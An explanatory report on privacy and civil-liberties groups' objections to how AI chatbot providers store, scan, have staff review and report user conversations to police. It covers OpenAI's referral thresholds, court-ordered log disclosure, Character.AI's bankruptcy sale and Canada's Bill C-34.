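# Privacy and civil-liberties groups' objections to AI providers scanning and reporting user chats

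## What happens to a chatbot conversation, and who objects

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on computers that their makers own or rent, so the company that runs the service, the provider, receives whatever a user types. The provider keeps a copy, checks it with software for signs of misuse, and sometimes has an employee read it. It may close the account, and it occasionally reports what it finds to the police. The police can also demand the record from the provider with a warrant, subpoena or court order.

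The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla, and other privacy and civil-liberties groups object to parts of how AI providers store, scan, and report user chats. A group can object to storing conversations without objecting to reporting murder threats, so each objection needs to be matched to the step it concerns. This section uses ChatGPT as its example because OpenAI has described its procedure in some detail.

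### The path of a conversation

OpenAI's servers have to process messages in readable form so the model can answer them. With an end-to-end encrypted messenger, by contrast, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys to read a message. The server then saves both sides of the chatbot conversation to the user's account, and this chat log normally stays there until the user deletes it.

A chatbot provider may keep a conversation after the user deletes it. In the privacy policy that ConductAtlas quotes in *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, OpenAI promises to remove deleted data within 30 days, but reserves the right to keep some of it longer for security, to deal with fraud and abuse, or to comply with the law. ChatGPT also offers a "temporary chat", which stays out of the user's history and out of model training, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Staff could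 read that copy, or a court could demand it. Lawsuits can extend retention further. OpenAI has held user data to meet its legal obligations in The New York Times's copyright case against it, with access limited to a small legal and security team.

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) lists the tools it uses to scan conversations: classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models (language models that work through a case before producing a result), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI uses them to examine users' behaviour as well as what they write. ChatGPT also uses "safety summaries", notes of context that help it recognise risks that only become clear over time. In OpenAI's own tests, these summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual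 accuracy, which is good but means that a summary could still misrepresent a user.

OpenAI has an internal channel for worrying user activity called AutoInvestigator, according to a February 2026 New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *When chatbots are used to plan violence*. OpenAI created the channel in 2025, after a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day. Once the police had named the driver, an OpenAI investigator looked him up and found that five days before the explosion he had asked ChatGPT about buying and setting off an explosive. Nobody at the company had noticed in time. AutoInvestigator sits on OpenAI's internal messaging platform and shows activity from ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 800 million a week. A monitoring system assesses that activity and creates an alert when a user seems to be moving towards something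 more frightening. The description comes from one member of OpenAI's investigations team, whom the company allowed to speak anonymously, and it includes no figures on how many alerts the system produces or how many are wrong.

When a chat is flagged, OpenAI says, trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case as low risk, find a breach of the rules, or escalate it for closer examination. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software can pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Tim Marple, a former member of the investigations team, told The New York Times that false alarms can come from people writing fiction, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who write credible-sounding threats to test how a chatbot handles them. Human review catches these mistakes,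 but it also exposes these users' chats to a stranger.

If reviewers find a serious enough breach, OpenAI closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases end there. In a small number, staff investigate further and rate the overall risk against "structured criteria" that OpenAI did not set out in the post. Some of those cases end in a referral, in which OpenAI voluntarily reports the case to the police, without a legal order.

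Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post, describes a Florida case from chat to sentencing. In May 2026 a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst wrote to ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her with flowers and a gun in the car park of her gym. The automated system flagged the chats, human reviewers examined them, and OpenAI reported them to the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives then compared the logs with screenshots of texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. This is about as favourable a case for referral as one could find, because the man was already harassing her from disposable phone numbers and the police had evidence from outside the chat.

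### OpenAI's threshold, and how it moved

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI explained when it may report users to the police, in a three-sentence passage of *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post mostly about users in mental distress. When OpenAI detects users "who are planning to harm others", it routes their conversations to "specialized pipelines", where "a small team trained on our usage policies" reviews them and may ban the account. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". OpenAI said it was "currently not referring" self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy and "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were furious.

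By April 2026, the wording had changed from "may refer" to "we notify", and the trigger had become "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", without the words "serious physical". That deletion may be less significant than it seems. A spokesperson still referred to "serious physical harm" in February, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, and in April OpenAI still reserved its deeper investigations for signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm".

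The more important change is in what OpenAI counts as imminent. Its criteria are now flexible enough to cover a user who never spells out a target, a means or a time. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter of 26 February that the company made this change after consulting mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. In June 2025, reviewers had banned an account without referring it because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Its owner went on to commit the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer that account under the new criteria, so the threshold for referral is now lower.

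In 2025, OpenAI said it was not "currently" referring self-harm cases to the police, but it did not repeat that promise in its April post. There it described steering people in distress towards crisis lines and, in the gravest cases, emergency help, and notifying parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. It mentioned the police only in relation to harm to others. The practice has probably not changed, since Huxiu still reported in August 2026 that OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases.

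On 30 October 2026, OpenAI added a way to intervene earlier. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will also be more cautious about giving information that someone could misuse if recent chats contain other warning signs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not define those signs.

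In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what OpenAI left out, including the countries involved, any arrests or charges that followed, and figures for earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those numbers.

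OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One is about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and he spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

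Like OpenAI, Anthropic has reported user conversations to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) counts two such reports of Claude conversations within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either.

### What the law requires and permits

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant, but it restricts only the government. It does not apply when a provider scans its own users' chats for its own reasons, however thorough the scan. It can apply if the government makes the company do the searching. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told The New York Times that a legal duty to report threats might turn companies into de facto government agents and their investigations into unconstitutional searches.

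The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when communications companies may disclose the content of users' messages. They generally may not give it to the government unless a legal demand compels them to. An emergency exception lets a provider disclose content if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. Whether the Act protects chatbot conversations as it protects email is disputed, but referrals fit the pattern of this exception.

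The exception permits a provider to disclose chats but does not require it to, and no judge checks the provider's belief before it discloses them. The exception also covers danger to "any person", which includes the user. OpenAI therefore chose not to report self-harm cases to the police, and it could reverse that decision without any change in the law.

Federal law requires a provider that learns of child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The law does not require providers to search for such material, but OpenAI does, and on 16 November 2026 it released a new detection tool, which it describes in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Federal law imposes no comparable duty for threats of violence. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence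 Among Kids* says that in such cases OpenAI followed "rules it wrote for itself", with very little outside oversight.

OpenAI reports on its *Trust & transparency* page that it made 126,597 submissions to the child-protection clearing house from January to June 2026. Over the same six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests. The 200 police referrals in a quarter are far fewer than the child-protection submissions, but more than the content and emergency requests of the previous half-year combined. The periods differ and one request may cover several accounts, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI now appears to volunteer conversations to the police more often than governments ask for them.

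### The four groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a member-supported nonprofit that defends civil liberties in digital technology. It was founded in 1990 and is based in San Francisco. It works largely through lawsuits and court briefs, and also writes guides to avoiding surveillance.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a research and advocacy nonprofit in Washington, D.C. It usually works by filing complaints with regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, submitting briefs in other parties' court cases, and requesting government records.

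The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a policy organisation in Washington that gets part of its funding from technology companies. It advises legislators and firms on how to write rules. In court, it mostly files briefs in cases that others have brought.

Mozilla consists of a nonprofit foundation and the company it owns, which develops the Firefox browser. It campaigns through petitions and by publishing consumer guides in which it judges products by how they handle personal data.

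Not all of these groups have taken a position on every step, and their objections concern different steps. The objection to holding and reading chats applies even if nothing leaves the company, because the company still keeps a log that its software scans and its employees can open. The objection to referral concerns a provider that decides, based on its own reading of a conversation, to report someone to the police. When the government demands chats, the state initiates the disclosure, and the provider may be unwilling. A person could accept the scanning and still oppose the referrals. Deleting chats quickly would leave investigators with much less to demand, but it would not protect a user whom the software flags during the chat.

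## Objections to collecting, keeping and reading chats

Collection covers what a user types, details such as the user's internet address, and whatever the provider infers from both. A provider that collects a great deal can build a profile of a person. Retention is how long the provider keeps that record. Chats kept for years may end up with a litigant, a buyer or a thief. In human review, the provider's staff or contractors read conversations, so strangers see what the user wrote.

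Most of these objections rest on data minimisation, the rule that a company should collect and keep only the data it needs to provide its service. The dispute is mostly over what data a chatbot company needs.

### What providers collect and use

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford examined what six US companies tell their users. They gathered 28 documents covering the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly in the versions current in May 2025. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

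All six companies appear to train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic used to ask permission, but since September 2025 it has trained on chats unless the user opts out. The evidence on Amazon is weaker because its written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot. Four of the six appear to train on teenagers' chats. Google does so only if the teenager opts in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI do so because they found no stated exception for teenagers. Only Microsoft said it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The companies typically don't train on business customers' chats unless the customer agrees.

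The team read the companies' policies but did not inspect their servers, so the study establishes what the companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than some of them actually do.

Providers also use chats to personalise the product. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a CDT brief by Sampson and Bogen (2025), explains how. In the simplest case, a user mentions a neighbourhood while asking about restaurants, and the chatbot uses that detail until the session ends. With long-term memory, the provider stores chat logs, summaries or extracted facts, such as the names of family members, and supplies them to the model in later conversations. In user modelling, other AI models look for patterns in the person's behaviour and compress them into a string of numbers, which the chatbot uses alongside each new prompt. It is hard to tell what information the string represents, so it is hard to let the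 user see or correct it.

Providers argue that memory makes their products more useful. Sampson and Bogen largely accept this, citing lessons adapted to students who might otherwise fall behind. They worry, however, that developers will seek ever more sensitive information to improve personalisation. Charging for subscriptions instead of selling advertisements may not help much, since knowing subscribers well also helps a company keep them.

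CDT's brief calls for controls that limit each piece of data to a purpose. Someone who mentions an illness to ask about symptoms could then stop the provider from using that information for advertising or in unrelated answers. This is more practical than asking companies to give up memory altogether, but it is hard to build because people mention illnesses while asking about other things, and the software has to recognise the sensitive part before it can restrict its use.

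EPIC worries more about the lack of legal limits. In January 2026 it objected to ChatGPT Health, a feature that accepts users' medical records. Sara Geoghegan, EPIC's senior counsel, warned that records lose the protection of HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, when a patient shares them with OpenAI. She says in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that the company is then "only bound by its own disclosures and promises", which it can change at any time. This slightly overstates the problem, because some state laws also apply. California's, for example, treats health information as sensitive and lets residents limit its use. But most of these protections depend on where the user lives.

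EPIC has also tried to use existing federal law. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), EPIC accused OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices, including building its models from personal information scraped from the web. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate, to seek the deletion of improperly obtained data and models, and to require informed consent. A year later, King and colleagues found three cases in which the FTC had made companies delete both data and algorithms, but no privacy action against a large developer of language models.

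### What users can switch off

Providers can reply that users have controls. A Mozilla Foundation guide published before 2025 recommends using a chatbot without an account, turning off ChatGPT's memory, opting out of training, and using Temporary Chat.

The advice is still fairly sound. EFF's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, last reviewed on 5 August 2026, also recommends guest modes and training opt-outs. Claude and ChatGPT keep temporary chats for 30 days, while Google's Gemini keeps them for 72 hours. Opting out of training matters more than it did when Mozilla wrote, because Claude users now have to opt out too.

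EFF warns against treating temporary chats as private, because the provider still stores them. Opting out of training does not stop a provider from keeping the data for other reasons, and once a model has trained on a chat, the provider usually cannot remove that chat's influence. EFF also warns that links for sharing a chat often create a public page that can appear in search results.

EFF says local models, which run on the user's own computer, are usually the most private option. They require some technical skill and a reasonably modern machine, and they can still leak data if the user lets them search the web. For most people, they are not yet a realistic substitute for ChatGPT.

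The controls let users keep chats out of training and limit how long they are stored, but anyone using an online chatbot must still send it the conversation. Sampson and Bogen also object to making users responsible for their own protection, because few people can make informed choices across dozens or hundreds of services. The Stanford findings support this objection, since King and colleagues had to consult six documents to work out OpenAI's practices and found no clear way to opt out of training at Meta.

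### Strangers reading chats

Mozilla advised people not to share anything with a chatbot that they would not want another person to see. Its guide quoted Google's notice that human reviewers read Gemini conversations. In 2025, King and colleagues found that Google still warned users about human review, asking them not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

That is a strange request, because the product invites people to talk about their health or their marriage. Removing the account name does not make chats anonymous, because people identify themselves in what they write. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

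Providers may also keep chats longer after reviewing them. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but if a reviewer had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, disconnected from the user's account.

The objection to human review is much stronger when companies read ordinary conversations to improve the model than when they check chats that software has flagged as possible threats. Users whose ordinary conversations are read have done nothing to prompt it, and the company could ask for volunteers instead. When a chat has been flagged, a human reader may clear an innocent user. Neither Mozilla nor EFF makes this distinction, though Mozilla mentions both kinds of review. CDT's brief and EPIC's summary of its chatbot bill do not discuss human reviewers.

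OpenAI said in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it was developing client-side encryption, which would scramble messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI could not read them. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious ones, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers. OpenAI did not explain how the reviewers would read a conversation that the company itself could not, which would require some exception to the encryption. Still, the plan suggests that OpenAI does not think safety requires staff to have general access to chats.

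### How long chats should last

Before ChatGPT existed, EPIC (2022) told the Justice Department that chatbots in the criminal justice system should collect only the data needed to provide the service and keep personal information only as long as the service requires. It also proposed that operators use the information only for the chatbot's stated purpose, with regular audits to check that they do. These chatbots explain court procedures or check in with people on probation, who may have no real alternative. ChatGPT's users have more choice, so EPIC's argument about consent applies less well to them than its rules do.

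EPIC cited Crisis Text Line as an example of what goes wrong. The suicide-prevention service had licensed data from its conversations with people in crisis to a company building customer-service software, and EPIC feared that others would now hesitate to write to it for help.

The providers' practices fall far short of EPIC's rule. King and colleagues classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, meaning that the companies did not periodically delete them. All six companies appeared to keep at least some data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise, so it evidently does not need five years of ordinary chats to run Claude.

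Stored chats can also be stolen. Before 2025, Mozilla reviewed romantic chatbots, with which people discuss things they would least like to see published, and found that about half accepted weak passwords.

Safety is the best argument for keeping chats, but it does not justify keeping all of them. Software cannot recognise a pattern that develops over weeks if the provider deletes every conversation immediately, and investigators may need to look back after an attack. The soldier who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days earlier, so a 30-day limit would have preserved his chats. Reviewers became aware of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account about eight months before the shooting, which is a reason to keep flagged conversations for longer. A provider could do that and still delete most people's chats within a month.

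### The copyright case against OpenAI

A provider may not be allowed to delete chats even if it wants to. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether it had reproduced their journalism.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the plaintiffs' request that OpenAI preserve all of its output logs, and asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). In May, she ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs, including consumer chats that users had deleted.

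EFF urged the court to lift the order. It argued that ChatGPT users should have a right to delete their data, a right that nineteen US states and the European Union already protect by law. Even chats about holidays and daily habits can together reveal someone's whole life, and a company can sell stored data, lose it to hackers or disclose it to the police. EFF accepted that courts often need to preserve evidence, but said this order covered millions of people on the unsupported assumption that users who delete chats are probably hiding copyright infringement.

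District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users might delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That claim is weaker than the one EFF attacked and is probably true, but it is a poor reason to keep everyone else's deleted chats.

By November 2025, OpenAI said it had restored users' ability to delete chats, but it was fighting an order from Wang to give the publishers 20 million conversations. OpenAI said it had sampled these at random from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample could not include anything users wrote while the preservation order was in force, which supports EFF's view that the preservation order was too broad. Business customers were again exempt.

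OpenAI proposed searching the sample and producing only conversations relevant to the publishers' claims. Wang refused, and Stein affirmed her orders in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Wang reasoned that OpenAI had removed identifying details and that a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the logs. OpenAI had failed to show how users' privacy was still at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

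Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) criticises Wang's faith in anonymisation and points out that nobody asked or notified the users. Her safeguards make publication unlikely, but they do much less to protect users' privacy from the lawyers and consultants who read the chats. Some chats may identify their writers even without a name.

Removing more detail can make chats unusable. In *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, Сизов (2026) reports that, according to the publishers, OpenAI redacted the sample so heavily that the court called it unusable. The publishers also allege that, before the lawsuit, OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats to measure how far ChatGPT infringed copyright. If so, OpenAI was using its customers' conversations to assess its legal exposure while telling the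 court that anonymising chats would be burdensome.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). By November, they were waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of their work was fair use, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

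In about four months, the number of chat logs the court had ordered OpenAI to produce grew from 20 million to more than 100 million. According to OpenAI, the publishers had at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Data minimisation would have left OpenAI with fewer old chats to produce, but it would not have helped against the preservation order, which overrode deletion.

### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

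Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) lists sexual conversations and confessions to "therapist" characters about self-harm among the coalition's concerns. The records link each chat to a profile and an internet address, and include the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged.

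Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". The attorneys general said that under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. Calli Schroeder of EPIC, quoted in the group's *AI Weekly* post, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". Of the four groups, only EPIC appears to have commented on the sale.

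Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to the anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On 18 November the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed a privacy ombudsman to the case. The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had been formed only five days earlier. Character.AI later disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

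Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer and says the chats are moving with the platform so that users can keep their accounts and histories. This is a fair point, since a new owner could not run the same service without the chats. The deal now excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, which meets one of the states' main demands. The buyer says it is committed to high privacy standards, but the announcement mentions no binding limit on reusing or reselling adults' chats. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

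Excluding the children's accounts from the sale may still leave information from them in the company's AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, notes that the models are also for sale, that Character.AI trains them on users' conversations, and that models can retain personal information. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models. He points to FTC orders that made the weight-loss company WW International and the photo app Everalbum destroy models built with improperly obtained data. EPIC asked for the same remedy in its complaint against OpenAI.

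### Whether EPIC's safety proposals would mean more monitoring

EPIC wants chatbot companies to collect less data, but it also wants them to prevent harm to users. These aims can conflict.

In early 2026, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay released the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model for state legislatures. As EPIC summarises it, the bill would make companies liable when their chatbots injure people. It would also stop them from using chats for targeted advertising, restrict profiling, ban training on minors' input, and require consent before training on adults' input.

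EPIC also supports A5607, a New Jersey chatbot liability bill that it says is based on a model bill. EPIC's *New Jersey Wants "Accountable" Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* argues for strong liability because many major chatbot companies "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits". The headline, from the website Reclaim the Net, raises a privacy objection. A company that may have to pay for a user's suicide has a reason to scan every chat for signs of distress, and to keep the logs in case it has to defend itself in court.

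EPIC would probably start its answer with its comparison of chatbots to faulty phone chargers. A manufacturer makes a charger safe before selling it and does not watch customers use it. A chatbot company could likewise test its model on invented conversations, stop it from posing as a therapist, and train it to respond well to someone in crisis, all without keeping a record of who said what. The "ongoing testing and risk monitoring" that EPIC requested in its FTC complaint could also take this form.

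The comparison works less well for harms that develop over many conversations, such as emotional dependence or delusions, both of which EPIC lists among the dangers of chatbots. To notice these harms, a company has to keep some information about the user. The ban on training on minors' input also gives companies a reason to find out which users are minors, although they could avoid much of that by training only on chats from adults who have opted in and confirmed their age.

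As EPIC summarizes it, its bill doesn't order companies to monitor users, but liability would push some of them to do so. The bill's limits on profiling might restrain this if they cover profiles made for safety. Character.AI's risk scores are a good reason to cover such profiles, because the company created the scores to flag users and they then became part of the records for sale. EPIC's 2022 rules would address this if legislators also applied them to safety data, so that companies could use the data only for safety and had to delete it when that purpose ended.

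## Objections to reporting users to the police

Providers now choose whether to refer a user to the police. People who accept these referrals may still oppose making them a legal duty. Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, said in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable", but he doesn't want a law that makes companies report more.

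### Who has objected

Most of the anger at OpenAI's August 2025 announcement came from users and individual commentators. Al-Sibai collected their reactions in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Many thought that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about defence lawyers who use AI, since they often write about crimes. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would guard against "swatting", in which someone impersonates an enemy and types threats to get the police sent to the enemy's home.

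Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, had less sympathy for the critics. He wrote that the policy was "entirely predictable" because people had sued OpenAI and campaigned against it over what unwell users did.

Al-Sibai also saw a contradiction between reporting users to the police and Sam Altman's call for ChatGPT conversations to be as private as talks with a therapist. The two conflict less than they seem to. Most US states recognise some version of the Tarasoff duty, under which a therapist may have to warn or protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens (Fortune, 2026). A chatbot with a therapist's confidentiality would presumably have the same exceptions.

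Other readers predicted that OpenAI would widen its reporting under outside pressure, and they were partly right. OpenAI has loosened its criteria for reporting threats to others, though it still doesn't appear to refer self-harm cases to the police.

None of the four groups appears in Al-Sibai's article. Greg Nojeim, who directs the Security and Surveillance Project at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), later told Politico's Digital Future Daily in February 2026 that this was "not an easy task" for any AI provider. The remark, which CDT reposted, is neither an objection nor an endorsement.

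EFF and EPIC appear to have taken no public position on reporting users to the police. EFF wants AI companies to require a warrant before giving the authorities access to data, but that rule is for answering government demands and is hard to read as a ban on voluntarily reporting a death threat. Mozilla's chatbot guide came out before OpenAI announced its policy.

The clearest objections to mandatory reporting come from Canadian critics outside the four groups. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and would be hard to confine to chatbots. Texts, emails and stored documents also pass through technology companies, and few people want Google to monitor their email for the police. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that laws written in response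 to a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one and may create new harms. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

Geist's comparison with email works well for privacy, but an email service doesn't answer its users. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun about three minutes before the 2025 shooting at Florida State University began, and received a detailed explanation. A company whose product helps with an attack has more responsibility than one that only carries messages. This responsibility is a stronger reason to fix the product's answers than to report its users.

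### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a Canadian user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity, and some of them wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson that draws on press reports. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

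OpenAI later said it had not seen credible and imminent planning. It also said reporting too readily can distress young people and their families, and may raise privacy concerns.

On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed two relatives at home and then five children and an educator at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She injured about 25 other people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), and then killed herself. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police two days later. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

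Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened legislation if the company did not change. O'Leary replied on 26 February that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned. She said the company had begun revising its criteria several months earlier, before the shooting. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of its automated scanning thresholds.

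The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF, 2026), a policing research organisation, said that OpenAI "clearly should've alerted" the Canadian authorities. It is much less clear that a report would have prevented the shooting. Mother Jones recounts that the police had gone to the shooter's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and that at one point they confiscated guns there and later returned them. She did not use those guns in the attack. Hospitals had also held her involuntarily. Officers who knew her might have taken a referral more seriously, but they already had several reasons to worry.

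OpenAI's ban accomplished little by itself, because it ended the company's view of one account while the user went on using another. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk. If a company considers someone dangerous enough to ban for violence, it is reasonable to ask why nobody else should know.

By September 2026, plaintiffs had filed 37 lawsuits in California over the shooting, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026). They claim that OpenAI failed to act on warnings of the shooter's intentions. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, had predicted in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* that litigation would determine what responsibility companies have to report. She also said it was unclear whether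 chatbots are covered by Section 230, the US law that generally shields internet companies from liability for users' posts. If the plaintiffs win, companies may behave as though they had a duty to report even if no legislature imposes one.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026 (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies. It would also put in place crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work*, 2026).

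The effect on privacy depends almost entirely on what such a protocol must contain. Showing a user a helpline number is harmless, but requiring the company to call the police would be mandatory reporting. The Canadian Press's description could fit either. Future regulations may settle the question, since the government has left dozens of key issues to them, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). The official statement on the bill's constitutional effects, *Bill C-34* (Department of Justice Canada, 2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. This means the department thinks the right is relevant, not that the bill violates it.

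The bill is not yet law. On 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the responsible minister, Marc Miller, can decide which amendments pass. Miller cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill to the committee, but the main disputes are over a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of online hate. A police-reporting rule could therefore get much less scrutiny than it deserves.

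### False alarms

Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms". Few users pose a real threat, so even a low error rate can flag more harmless people than dangerous ones.

Suppose that a chatbot has 800 million users, of whom 800 are planning violence. Suppose also that its scanning software is very good, flagging 90% of the planners and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. The software would produce 720 true flags and about 800,000 false ones, because only one user in a million is planning violence.

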